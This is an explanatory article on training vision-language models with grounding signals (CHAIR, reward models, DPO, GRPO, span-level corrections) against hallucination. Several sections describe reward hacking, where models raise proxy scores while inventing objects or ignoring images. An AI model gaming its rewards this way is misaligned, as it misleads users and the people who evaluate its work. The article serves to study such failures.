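# Grounding signals as rewards and preference data for vision-language models, and how models exploit them

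## Vision-language models, hallucination and learning from rewards

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. The models also produce hallucinations, which in this field are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Hallucinations often sound reasonable, so a reader who can't see the image is unlikely to catch them.

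Some remedies for hallucination check a response against the image and use the result in training, either as a reward or as a label that marks one response as better than another. Any such score or label is a grounding signal. Its usefulness depends a good deal on the training method, because the method determines which words in a response receive credit or blame.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa beside a red cup, with a cushion and a lamp in the background. A user asks for a description, and the model answers, "A dog is lying on a sofa beside a red cup, with a tennis ball between its paws." The description is correct except for the last phrase, because the photograph shows no ball.

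### How a picture enters a language model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the user's prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it.

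To let a language model process images, developers attach an image encoder, a separate network that typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design as an encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects the two. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), that mechanism is a single matrix. It maps each patch's vector into the space in which the language model represents words, and the results are called visual tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, which go in front of the text tokens, and the language model then generates text as usual. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025),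 the newer Qwen3-VL models have the same parts, but they merge each two-by-two block of visual features into one token and also feed features from the middle of the encoder into the first layers of the language model.

This arrangement does not require the model to use the visual tokens. After "with a tennis", it can predict the next word from the image, but also from the sentence so far and from patterns learned from text in which dogs and balls often appear together.

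### When language habits override the picture

The suspicion that hallucinations come from such habits is older than today's models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a model that was given only the preceding words of a caption, and measured how highly it ranked the objects that captioning systems had made up. Systems that hallucinated more made errors that agreed more closely with this text-only model. One system captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork, and "fork" was the text-only model's top prediction for that place in the sentence. In a more recent example from *NoLan* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-13B produces "seven" both when shown Snow White with six dwarfs and when given no image.

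An error like this could also mean that the model cannot count dwarfs, which would require a different fix. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations. The researchers edited images so that one property broke the usual pattern, as with a three-legged peacock, for which models often answer "2". They then added solved examples with other images to the prompt. These should help a model that can count legs but falls back on what it knows about peacocks, and do little for one that cannot count them. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited images and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Blocking the visual tokens that encoded the animal's identity raised the counting accuracy of Gemma-4 31B from 40.9% to 58.8%, a larger gain than from blocking the same number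 of random tokens. Both results indicate that the models already had the visual evidence they needed to count the legs.

The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs. The examples did not reliably help with plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16, so some errors are failures of perception.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, had models fill gaps in sentences such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", paired with a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They compared each model's choice of word with its answers to simple questions about the same picture. When Gemma 3 4B stuck to a wrong word that the text alone had suggested, it still recognised the right activity in the image 92.9% of the time. But it rejected the wrong alternative ("Are the women playing volleyball?") in only 16.1% of those cases, compared with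 59.8% of cases where the image had corrected its first guess. Even when they answered every question about the picture correctly, all five models completed the sentence less accurately if the text very strongly suggested another word. These last differences are small, between 1.8 and 7.8 points, and some are based on a few dozen cases. Fang and colleagues also note that larger models more often reject the word suggested by the text.

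Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, a benchmark for hallucination, list possible causes besides language habits, including errors in the training data and information that the encoder loses. Errors in the training data are a plausible cause. To teach LLaVA to converse about images, Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write about 158,000 sample exchanges from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images themselves. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, later pointed out that some of the answers do not match their images.

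### Counting errors: CHAIR and coverage

Rohrbach and colleagues also supplied the measure that most later work reports. CHAIR compares the objects that a text mentions with the objects in the image, and it comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{responses with at least one such object}}{\text{all responses}}$$

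The description of the dog mentions a dog, a sofa, a cup and a ball. One of the four is not in the image, so the per-object score is 1/4. The description also counts as a failure on the per-response score, because one invented object is enough. Lower is better on both scores.

The original version of CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object outlined in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A program maps synonyms onto those kinds, so that "player" counts as a person, and keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR uses both the outlines and captions written by people to determine which objects are in a photograph, because each source misses some. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. CHAIR checks only whether the objects mentioned are present, so it would not have counted an error if the model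 had wrongly described the cup as blue.

A response can also avoid errors by mentioning very little, which is why CHAIR usually travels with a second number. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are in the image}}{\text{all objects in the image}}$$

Counting the cushion and the lamp, the example image has five objects. The description names three of them, so its coverage is 3/5. "A dog on a sofa" would lower CHAIR to zero and coverage to 2/5.

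The AMBER benchmark of Wang and colleagues computes both CHAIR and coverage on 1,004 images. In 2023, GPT-4V had a per-object CHAIR of 4.6% and a coverage of 67.1%, and 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 7.8%, 51.0% and 36.4%. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026), which uses CHAIR and AMBER to evaluate methods for reducing hallucination, still pairs an error score with a coverage score from the same response on each benchmark.

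Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, though. As *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, AMBER computes a score for each image and averages those scores, while the original CHAIR pools the objects mentioned across all responses. If one response invents one of its two objects and another gets all eight of its objects right, pooling gives a score of 1/10 and averaging gives 1/4.

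### A reward model and a leash

A measure like CHAIR needs a list of what is in the image. Most images have no such list, and a list would leave out much of what people want from an answer. The older way to get a training signal is to ask people which of two responses they prefer.

Sun and colleagues were the first to take this route with a vision-language model. They collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000. Their instructions told the crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations and, where neither had any, the more helpful one. From the comparisons they trained a reward model, a network that reads the image, the prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its loss, for one comparison, is

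$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The assumption behind it, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the better response scores one point higher, the model puts that chance at 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the better response scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

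Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The model in training, the policy $\pi$, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(I,x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

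The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response whose probability has risen from one in a thousand to one in ten loses about 0.46 reward points, which the improvement in score has to outweigh. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

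A poor reward can make hallucination worse. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning systems before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, which scores a caption's similarity to human-written ones. One system's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. They guessed that CIDEr penalizes invented objects too lightly. This is a mild early case of what people now call reward hacking, where the score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

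### DPO: preferences without a reward model

The procedure above needs a reward model, a policy that keeps generating fresh responses, and usually further networks besides. Rafailov and colleagues showed that direct preference optimisation, or DPO, can do without most of this. Their argument starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solved for the reward, that equation reads

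$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \text{a term that does not depend on } y$$

A comparison involves only the difference between two rewards for the same image and prompt, so the awkward last term cancels. What remains goes straight into the reward-model loss. With the image written in, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write it in *MDPO*, the result is

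$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

The policy now replaces the reward model, and the data are a fixed set of pairs. For the photograph of the dog, the preferred response might be the description without the ball and the rejected one the description with it. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Training widens the gap between the two logarithms, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the preferred response need not become more likely. In their MDPO experiments,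 Wang and colleagues found that its probability often fell during training. The loss still falls in such cases if the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

However, the label applies to the whole response. When two responses differ in many places, the loss contains no information about which difference determined the label.

### GRPO: marking on a curve

Some questions have answers that a program can check, so training on them does not require human preferences. A verifier, the rule or model that decides whether a response earns a reward, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for text-only mathematics, and GRPO has become a common way to train on such rewards.

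The difficulty it addresses is that a reward means little without a point of comparison. A 1 on an easy question is no achievement. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response $i$, which is how much better than its group the algorithm treats it as being, is

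$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's own reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of all the rewards in its group. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a token can gain from moving far in one round, and a KL penalty again ties the policy to a reference. In *DeepSeekMath* the group had 64 responses.

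Four are enough to show how it works. The image is the one of the dog on the sofa, the question is "What colour is the cup?", and the verifier checks only the colour in the final answer.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog with a tennis ball is lying beside the cup. The cup is red." | 1 | +1 |
| "The cup beside the dog is red." | 1 | +1 |
| "The dog is lying on a sofa. The cup is blue." | 0 | −1 |
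| "The cup is white." | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right responses each receive an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones receive −1. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the verifier's rewards would have provided no training signal. By contrast, a single right response among 64 receives an advantage of about 7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong.

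GRPO in this form gives every token in a response the same advantage, shown in the last column of the table, whether or not the token describes the image accurately. In the first response, "with a tennis ball" gets +1, just as "red" does. In the third, the true statement that the dog is lying on a sofa gets −1. The reward doesn't measure whether there is a ball in the image. Over many samples, some of these effects cancel. If the ball is mentioned as often in wrong answers as in right ones, training doesn't change how often the model mentions it. If for some reason it is mentioned more often in right answers, training makes the model mention it more.

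A finer signal would supply that information. It could put a negative value on "with a tennis ball" and leave the credit for "red" unchanged, so that the correction applies to the span (the run of consecutive tokens) that is wrong. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Doing this for images, however, requires a person or system to judge each phrase against the picture, and the policy will then be trained on those judgements, including the mistaken ones.

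In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often perception is at fault when a model errs after ordinary GRPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, with rewards for correct answers only, then checked by hand 200 of its errors on four benchmarks that include geometry and logic problems. They attributed 67% to perception. In one, the model attached the label $x$ to the wrong side of a figure and reasoned from there. The remaining errors were faults of logic or arithmetic, or final answers that disagreed with the preceding steps. Wang and colleagues blame the GRPO objective, which gives the model no incentive to ground its responses in the image. The count alone cannot establish that, since it covers one small model after training and a model may perceive poorly for reasons unrelated to its reward.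 It does suggest that a reward for the final answer leaves many perception errors uncorrected, and it led them to add a term to the objective that rewards the policy for depending on the image.

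## What a grounding signal measures and when optimising it counts as reward hacking

People use "grounding" for three properties of a vision-language model: how much its output depends on the image, whether it avoids describing objects that aren't there, and how well it can point to the right part of a picture. The term that Wang, Guo and colleagues added to GRPO rewards the first, and CHAIR measures the second by counting the objects that a description invents. A score for one property can rise without any change in the other two.

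### Truth, location and dependence

A statement is true of an image if the image supports it. A model has the location right if the box it draws matches the thing it describes. The usual measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the drawn box and the annotated box overlap divided by the area they cover together. An output depends on the image if a different image would have produced a different output. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express dependence as a difference of log-probabilities:

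$$A(I,x,y) = \log p(y \mid I,x) - \log p(y \mid \varnothing,x)$$

where $\varnothing$ is a blank image. If the probability of "red" as the colour of the cup is 0.3 with a blank image and 0.9 with the photograph, the difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The same probabilities for "blue" would also give 1.1, because nothing in the formula refers to the actual colour of the cup.

A statement can be true without depending on the image. A model asked what the dog is lying on may well answer "a sofa" without receiving a photograph, because dogs in pictures often lie on sofas. Guesses like this can score well on public benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six such benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Picking at random among the listed options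 would account for part of that. But they also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and on held-out questions it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A model can draw the right box around an object and still describe the object wrongly, for example by calling a red cup blue. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on crowded scenes, where each object in question has on average 47.7 others of its kind around it. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions about attributes correctly on real images. Marking the object in the picture, so that the model didn't have to find it, raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average, but many answers were still wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that attention (the weights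 that set how much the model draws on each token) in the deeper layers concentrated on the region that people had marked as the evidence, even when the model's answer was wrong. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) added box-drawing tasks to training and found that the models still invented objects in open captions about as often as before.

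Accurate boxes and correct answers often go together. In *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), wrong answers tend to have lower IoU. *SciEGQA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 across models between box quality and answer accuracy, but in that setup the predicted box determines what a second model sees when it answers, so a bad box removes the evidence.

An output can also change with the image and be wrong every time. A model that answers "blue" for a photograph of a red cup, and "white" when the cup is blurred, depends on the image but is wrong both times. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of questions where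 its probabilities changed least, and none in the fifth where they changed most. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the order reversed, with 15.0% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% in the most sensitive. Each fifth has at most 100 questions, so the reversal rests on few answers, but it doesn't support the idea that more dependence on the image always means fewer errors.

A model can also put its box in the right location without depending on the image. For example, a model that puts its box in the middle of every photograph will hit a fair number of dogs.

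### Where signals come from and what they score

Grounding signals differ in who or what makes the judgement, and in how much text or picture each judgement covers.

| Source | Example for the photograph of the dog | Unit | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A crowdworker prefers the description without the ball | Response | Truth, mixed with taste |
| People | An annotator marks "with a tennis ball between its paws" | Sentence or span | Truth |
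| AI judge | A second model rejects "There is a tennis ball" | Single fact or sentence | Truth, as far as the judge can tell |
| Annotated boxes | IoU between the model's box for the cup and the annotator's | Region | Location |
| The model's own probabilities | Drop in the probability of "red" when the cup is blurred | Token | Dependence |

The AI judge in the table works like FaithScore, one of the measures that Geigle and colleagues used. A language model splits a description into single facts, a second model judges whether each fact is correct for the image, and the score is the share judged correct. If the description with the tennis ball splits into five facts and only the ball is wrong, it scores 0.8. Training need not reward each fact separately, however. If that 0.8 were used as a GRPO reward, it would apply to every token in the response, including "tennis ball".

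Each source has a weakness. Human judges are expensive and overlook things. An AI judge may misread the same images the policy misreads, especially if the two were trained on similar data. Annotations cover only what the annotators chose to label. The model's own probabilities require only a second pass with an altered image, but because they use no labels, they contain no information about what is true.

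### What makes a reward hackable

All of these signals are candidates for a proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of the quality people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under the reward people want, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

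$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose the verifier that checks only the colour of the cup scores two policies. The first names the right colour in 80% of its answers and never invents anything. The second names the right colour in 90% of its answers but mentions a nonexistent tennis ball in all of them. The verifier gives the first policy 0.8 and the second 0.9. If people want answers without any false statement, the first policy should still score 0.8, but the second should score zero.

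Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if one reward is constant or both rank all the policies in the same order. A proxy that distinguishes between policies but doesn't reproduce the right ranking exactly is therefore hackable. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a sum. For every situation $s$ and action $a$, it multiplies the reward by how often the policy takes that action there:

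$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each reward thus defines the direction in the space of frequencies $F$ in which its sum grows fastest. When two rewards define different directions, some step raises one sum and lowers the other. If the set of policies has volume, it has room for a small step in any direction, including this one, and the policies at the two ends of this step are a hackable pair.

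One of their examples shows that whether a reward can be hacked depends on the set of policies allowed. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to its owner, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each plan fixes which rooms the robot cleans, a plan with a higher reward is never worse for the owner, but this no longer holds if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on average and is worth 1.9.

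Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the frequencies of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

### From a possible exploit to an actual one

It is tempting to conclude that every grounding signal will be exploited. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Spelled out for grounding signals, the argument needs four premises:

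1. Every available signal ranks some policies differently from the quality people want.
2. If it does, there are two policies that the signal and the wanted quality put in opposite order.
3. From the actual starting model, the changes that raise the signal sooner or later include some that lower the quality.
4. Nothing stops training before that point.

The gaps between truth, location and dependence are good evidence for the first premise. The second premise is the theorem, which does not strictly apply to real networks. A policy assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible image and text, which takes far more numbers than a network has parameters, so the policies that one network can represent have no volume in the space of all policies. But a hackable pair still exists if, at some setting of the parameters, the signal and the quality improve fastest in different directions.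 The two directions are very unlikely to agree at every setting.

The theorem does not establish the third premise. It proves that some change of policy would raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward, but limited training may never make that change. The definition also counts harmless pairs of policies, such as one containing an excellent policy with a low proxy score that training is unlikely to discover. The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to policies with nearly the best proxy score, but it does not predict which of them a training run will reach. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

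A later paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), considers methods in which a single parameter controls how strongly the proxy is optimised. Its theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", shows that the true reward has at most one turning point as this parameter increases. The theorem does not prove that reward hacking is inevitable, because the true reward may keep rising instead of rising and then falling.

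Developers can counter the fourth premise by stopping early or penalising distance from the starting model. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use that starting model in a rival definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the wanted reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less of the wanted reward than the base policy earned. This excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. They also prove that the proxy reward, minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy, gives a lower bound on the improvement in the wanted reward. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty, and estimating the correlation requires an independent measure of quality. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts their definition.

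Experimenters tend to use the term "reward hacking" more loosely, including cases where the wanted quality stops improving without getting worse, which Laidlaw and colleagues would not count. Since nobody can measure the wanted quality directly, experimenters rely on an oracle, a judgement that is stronger than the proxy but takes more resources to obtain. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters as the oracle, and acknowledge that it is not a perfect ground truth.

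### Failures that resemble reward hacking

A model may ignore images before it ever receives a reward. Ahmed and colleagues show how little ordinary training does to prevent this. The usual loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the difference is exactly

$$H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid I,x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. If nine cups in ten are red and the photograph settles the colour, the difference is 0.33. With two equally common colours, it would be 0.69. So the easier an answer is to guess from the question, the less a model gains by using the image.

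In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 ordinary pictures, for example of animals' legs. When the pictures were edited to change the correct count, it kept its old answer in 131 cases. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still confidently confirmed that an object was present after it had been removed from the image. The experimenters had not trained these models on any grounding reward, so blaming a reward for such a failure requires comparing the trained policy with its starting point. Yao and colleagues' Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is based on this idea.

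A reward that is merely noisy is a different problem. Suppose a verifier reverses its verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the response. A policy that is right in a share $q$ of cases then earns, on average,

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,q$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, this is $0.2 + 0.6q$. The noise slows learning by shrinking the gap between good and bad policies, but the better policy still gets more reward on average. A policy can exploit a verifier's mistakes only if those mistakes favour some kind of response, as when an object detector reports a tennis ball whenever a dog is present.

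In a training collapse, the policy's output degenerates, for instance into repetition. This happened in some runs with the image-dependence term of Wang, Guo and colleagues. A collapse is also reward hacking if the reward keeps rising as the text gets worse, but if the reward falls along with the quality, the cause is unstable training.

### Why images might make it worse

The survey by Wang and colleagues explains reward hacking with what it calls the proxy compression hypothesis. A reward reduces the many things people want from a response to one number, so responses of very different quality receive the same score. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards the worse ones, because they are easier to produce, and the policy and its evaluator may develop the same blind spots. For models that take images, the survey names three causes: rewards that check only the final answer, language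 habits that outweigh visual evidence, and fixed scoring rules with loopholes.

Equal scores, like those of the two right answers in the GRPO example, do not by themselves make a policy favour one response over the other. The hypothesis therefore depends on the empirical claim that the worse response is the easier way to earn a reward.

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos, rewarding correct answers and, to a small extent, their format. On a separate set of questions, Xu measured how often the model's answer stayed the same when the video's frames were shuffled. The share rose from 0.75–0.78 to about 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24, and a second run with a different random seed did the same. The survey predicts a change in this direction, but most of the insensitivity was there at the start, and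 the result comes from a single model. An unchanged answer can also be well grounded, since shuffling leaves each frame intact and some answers, such as the colour of a cup, do not depend on the order of the frames.

Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever a correct answer stayed the same after the shuffling. At the highest setting, the share of unchanged answers fell to 0.48, and accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as the part that the shortcut had inflated. The reward formula suggests another explanation, which is that rewarding dependence in this way encouraged wrong answers. A correct answer in the right format scores 1 before the penalty, and a wrong one scores 0.1. The highest setting subtracts 2, so a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling scores −1, which is less than a wrong answer scores.

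Language habits are well documented, but the model already has them before reinforcement learning begins. They help to explain which shortcut is easiest for it to find. Of the three causes, only language habits are specific to models with images, since text-only models are also rewarded for final answers alone and by rules with loopholes.

A policy cannot maximise IoU by inflating its boxes, although Wang and colleagues give this as an example of a loophole. When a box contains the whole target, IoU is the target's area divided by the box's area. A box around an entire photograph would therefore score 0.02 for a cup that fills 2% of it, and only the exact box scores 1. Inflating boxes can increase the reward under looser rules, such as one that gives full credit to any box that contains the target.

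## Marked errors as preference data

An annotator who marks "with a tennis ball between its paws" as false gives more information than one who prefers another description, because the mark also locates the error. DPO learns from comparisons between two responses, so methods usually keep the original description as the rejected response and use a corrected copy as the preferred one. They differ in who writes the corrected copy and whether the loss uses the error's location.

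### Human corrections and dense DPO

For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite only the false segments of responses from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the photograph of the dog, an annotator might replace the phrase about the ball with "with a cushion in the background". The researchers collected about 1,400 pairs of original and corrected responses. The annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

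They argue for corrections over rankings because two separately written responses differ randomly in wording as well as in accuracy, and perhaps also in a stylistic habit that happens to go with the better answers. A model that learned such a habit would be reward hacking. A correction leaves most of the wording unchanged, so nearly all of the remaining difference is about the image.

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Dense DPO replaces $\log \pi(y \mid I,x)$ with a weighted average:

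$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\left(\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log p(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log p(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ the extra weight, which Yu, Yao and colleagues set to 5. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, 2 of them corrected. With equal weights, the corrected tokens make up 2/20, or 10%, of the score. With a weight of 5, they make up 10/(18 + 10), or 36%.

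Ordinary DPO already does some of this when the edits are small. The words before the first correction have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the loss. Words after it follow different text, so they don't cancel exactly, but their probabilities should usually be similar. The extra weight therefore adds less than one would expect from the increase from 10% to 36%.

On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO photographs, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2%. When people checked 146 responses for errors of every kind, the share with at least one fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections account for only part of this second drop, because the recipe also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of visual questions with human answers, which alone lowered the share to 65.1%.

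### Marked spans without a correction

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used marked errors without corrected copies. Ten annotators labelled parts of 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP generated for 4,000 COCO photographs. The labels were "accurate", "inaccurate", "analysis" for subjective remarks such as a comment on the vibrancy of urban life, and "unsure". They also used this dataset, M-HalDetect, to train a reward model.

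Their fine-grained DPO treats each span as good, bad or neutral, and gives each good or bad span a loss of its own:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\rho) & \text{if the span is good} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta\rho) & \text{if the span is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the logarithm of the span's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, given everything that comes before it. Neutral spans contribute nothing. With $\beta$ at 0.5, as in their experiments, halving the probability of "with a tennis ball between its paws" lowers that span's loss from 0.69 to 0.53.

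Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the loss on a good span can fall only if the good text becomes more likely. But as Yu, Yao and colleagues point out, a bad label doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

On 50 new photographs, training raised the accurate share of the descriptive text from 71% to 83% when "analysis" was a neutral label. When Gunjal and colleagues counted it as bad, the share was 70%, no better than before training. They suspect that InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective remark. If they are right, penalising that harmless remark also makes the model less likely to stop, so it carries on after running out of accurate things to mention and can hallucinate.

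### An AI judge that grades severity

Neither method separates minor errors, such as a wrong shade of red, from serious ones, such as an invented person. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-4V to check responses sentence by sentence and grade each error 1 (a minor detail), 2 (noticeable) or 3 (changes the viewer's understanding of the scene). They trained an open model on these judgements to detect and grade errors. This detector then listed the errors in further responses, and LLaVA-1.5-13B used the lists to rewrite those responses. By their estimate, 16,000 preference pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $4,800 for human annotation.

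Their method, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's part of the loss by its average severity $S$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - S\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

$S$ is the average error grade over all sentences, with accurate sentences counted as zero. A five-sentence description therefore has $S = 0.6$ if it contains one error of grade 3, and $S = 0.2$ if it contains one error of grade 1. The worse error gets the larger weight, but both weights are below 1, the value in ordinary DPO, and the same error counts for less in a longer description.

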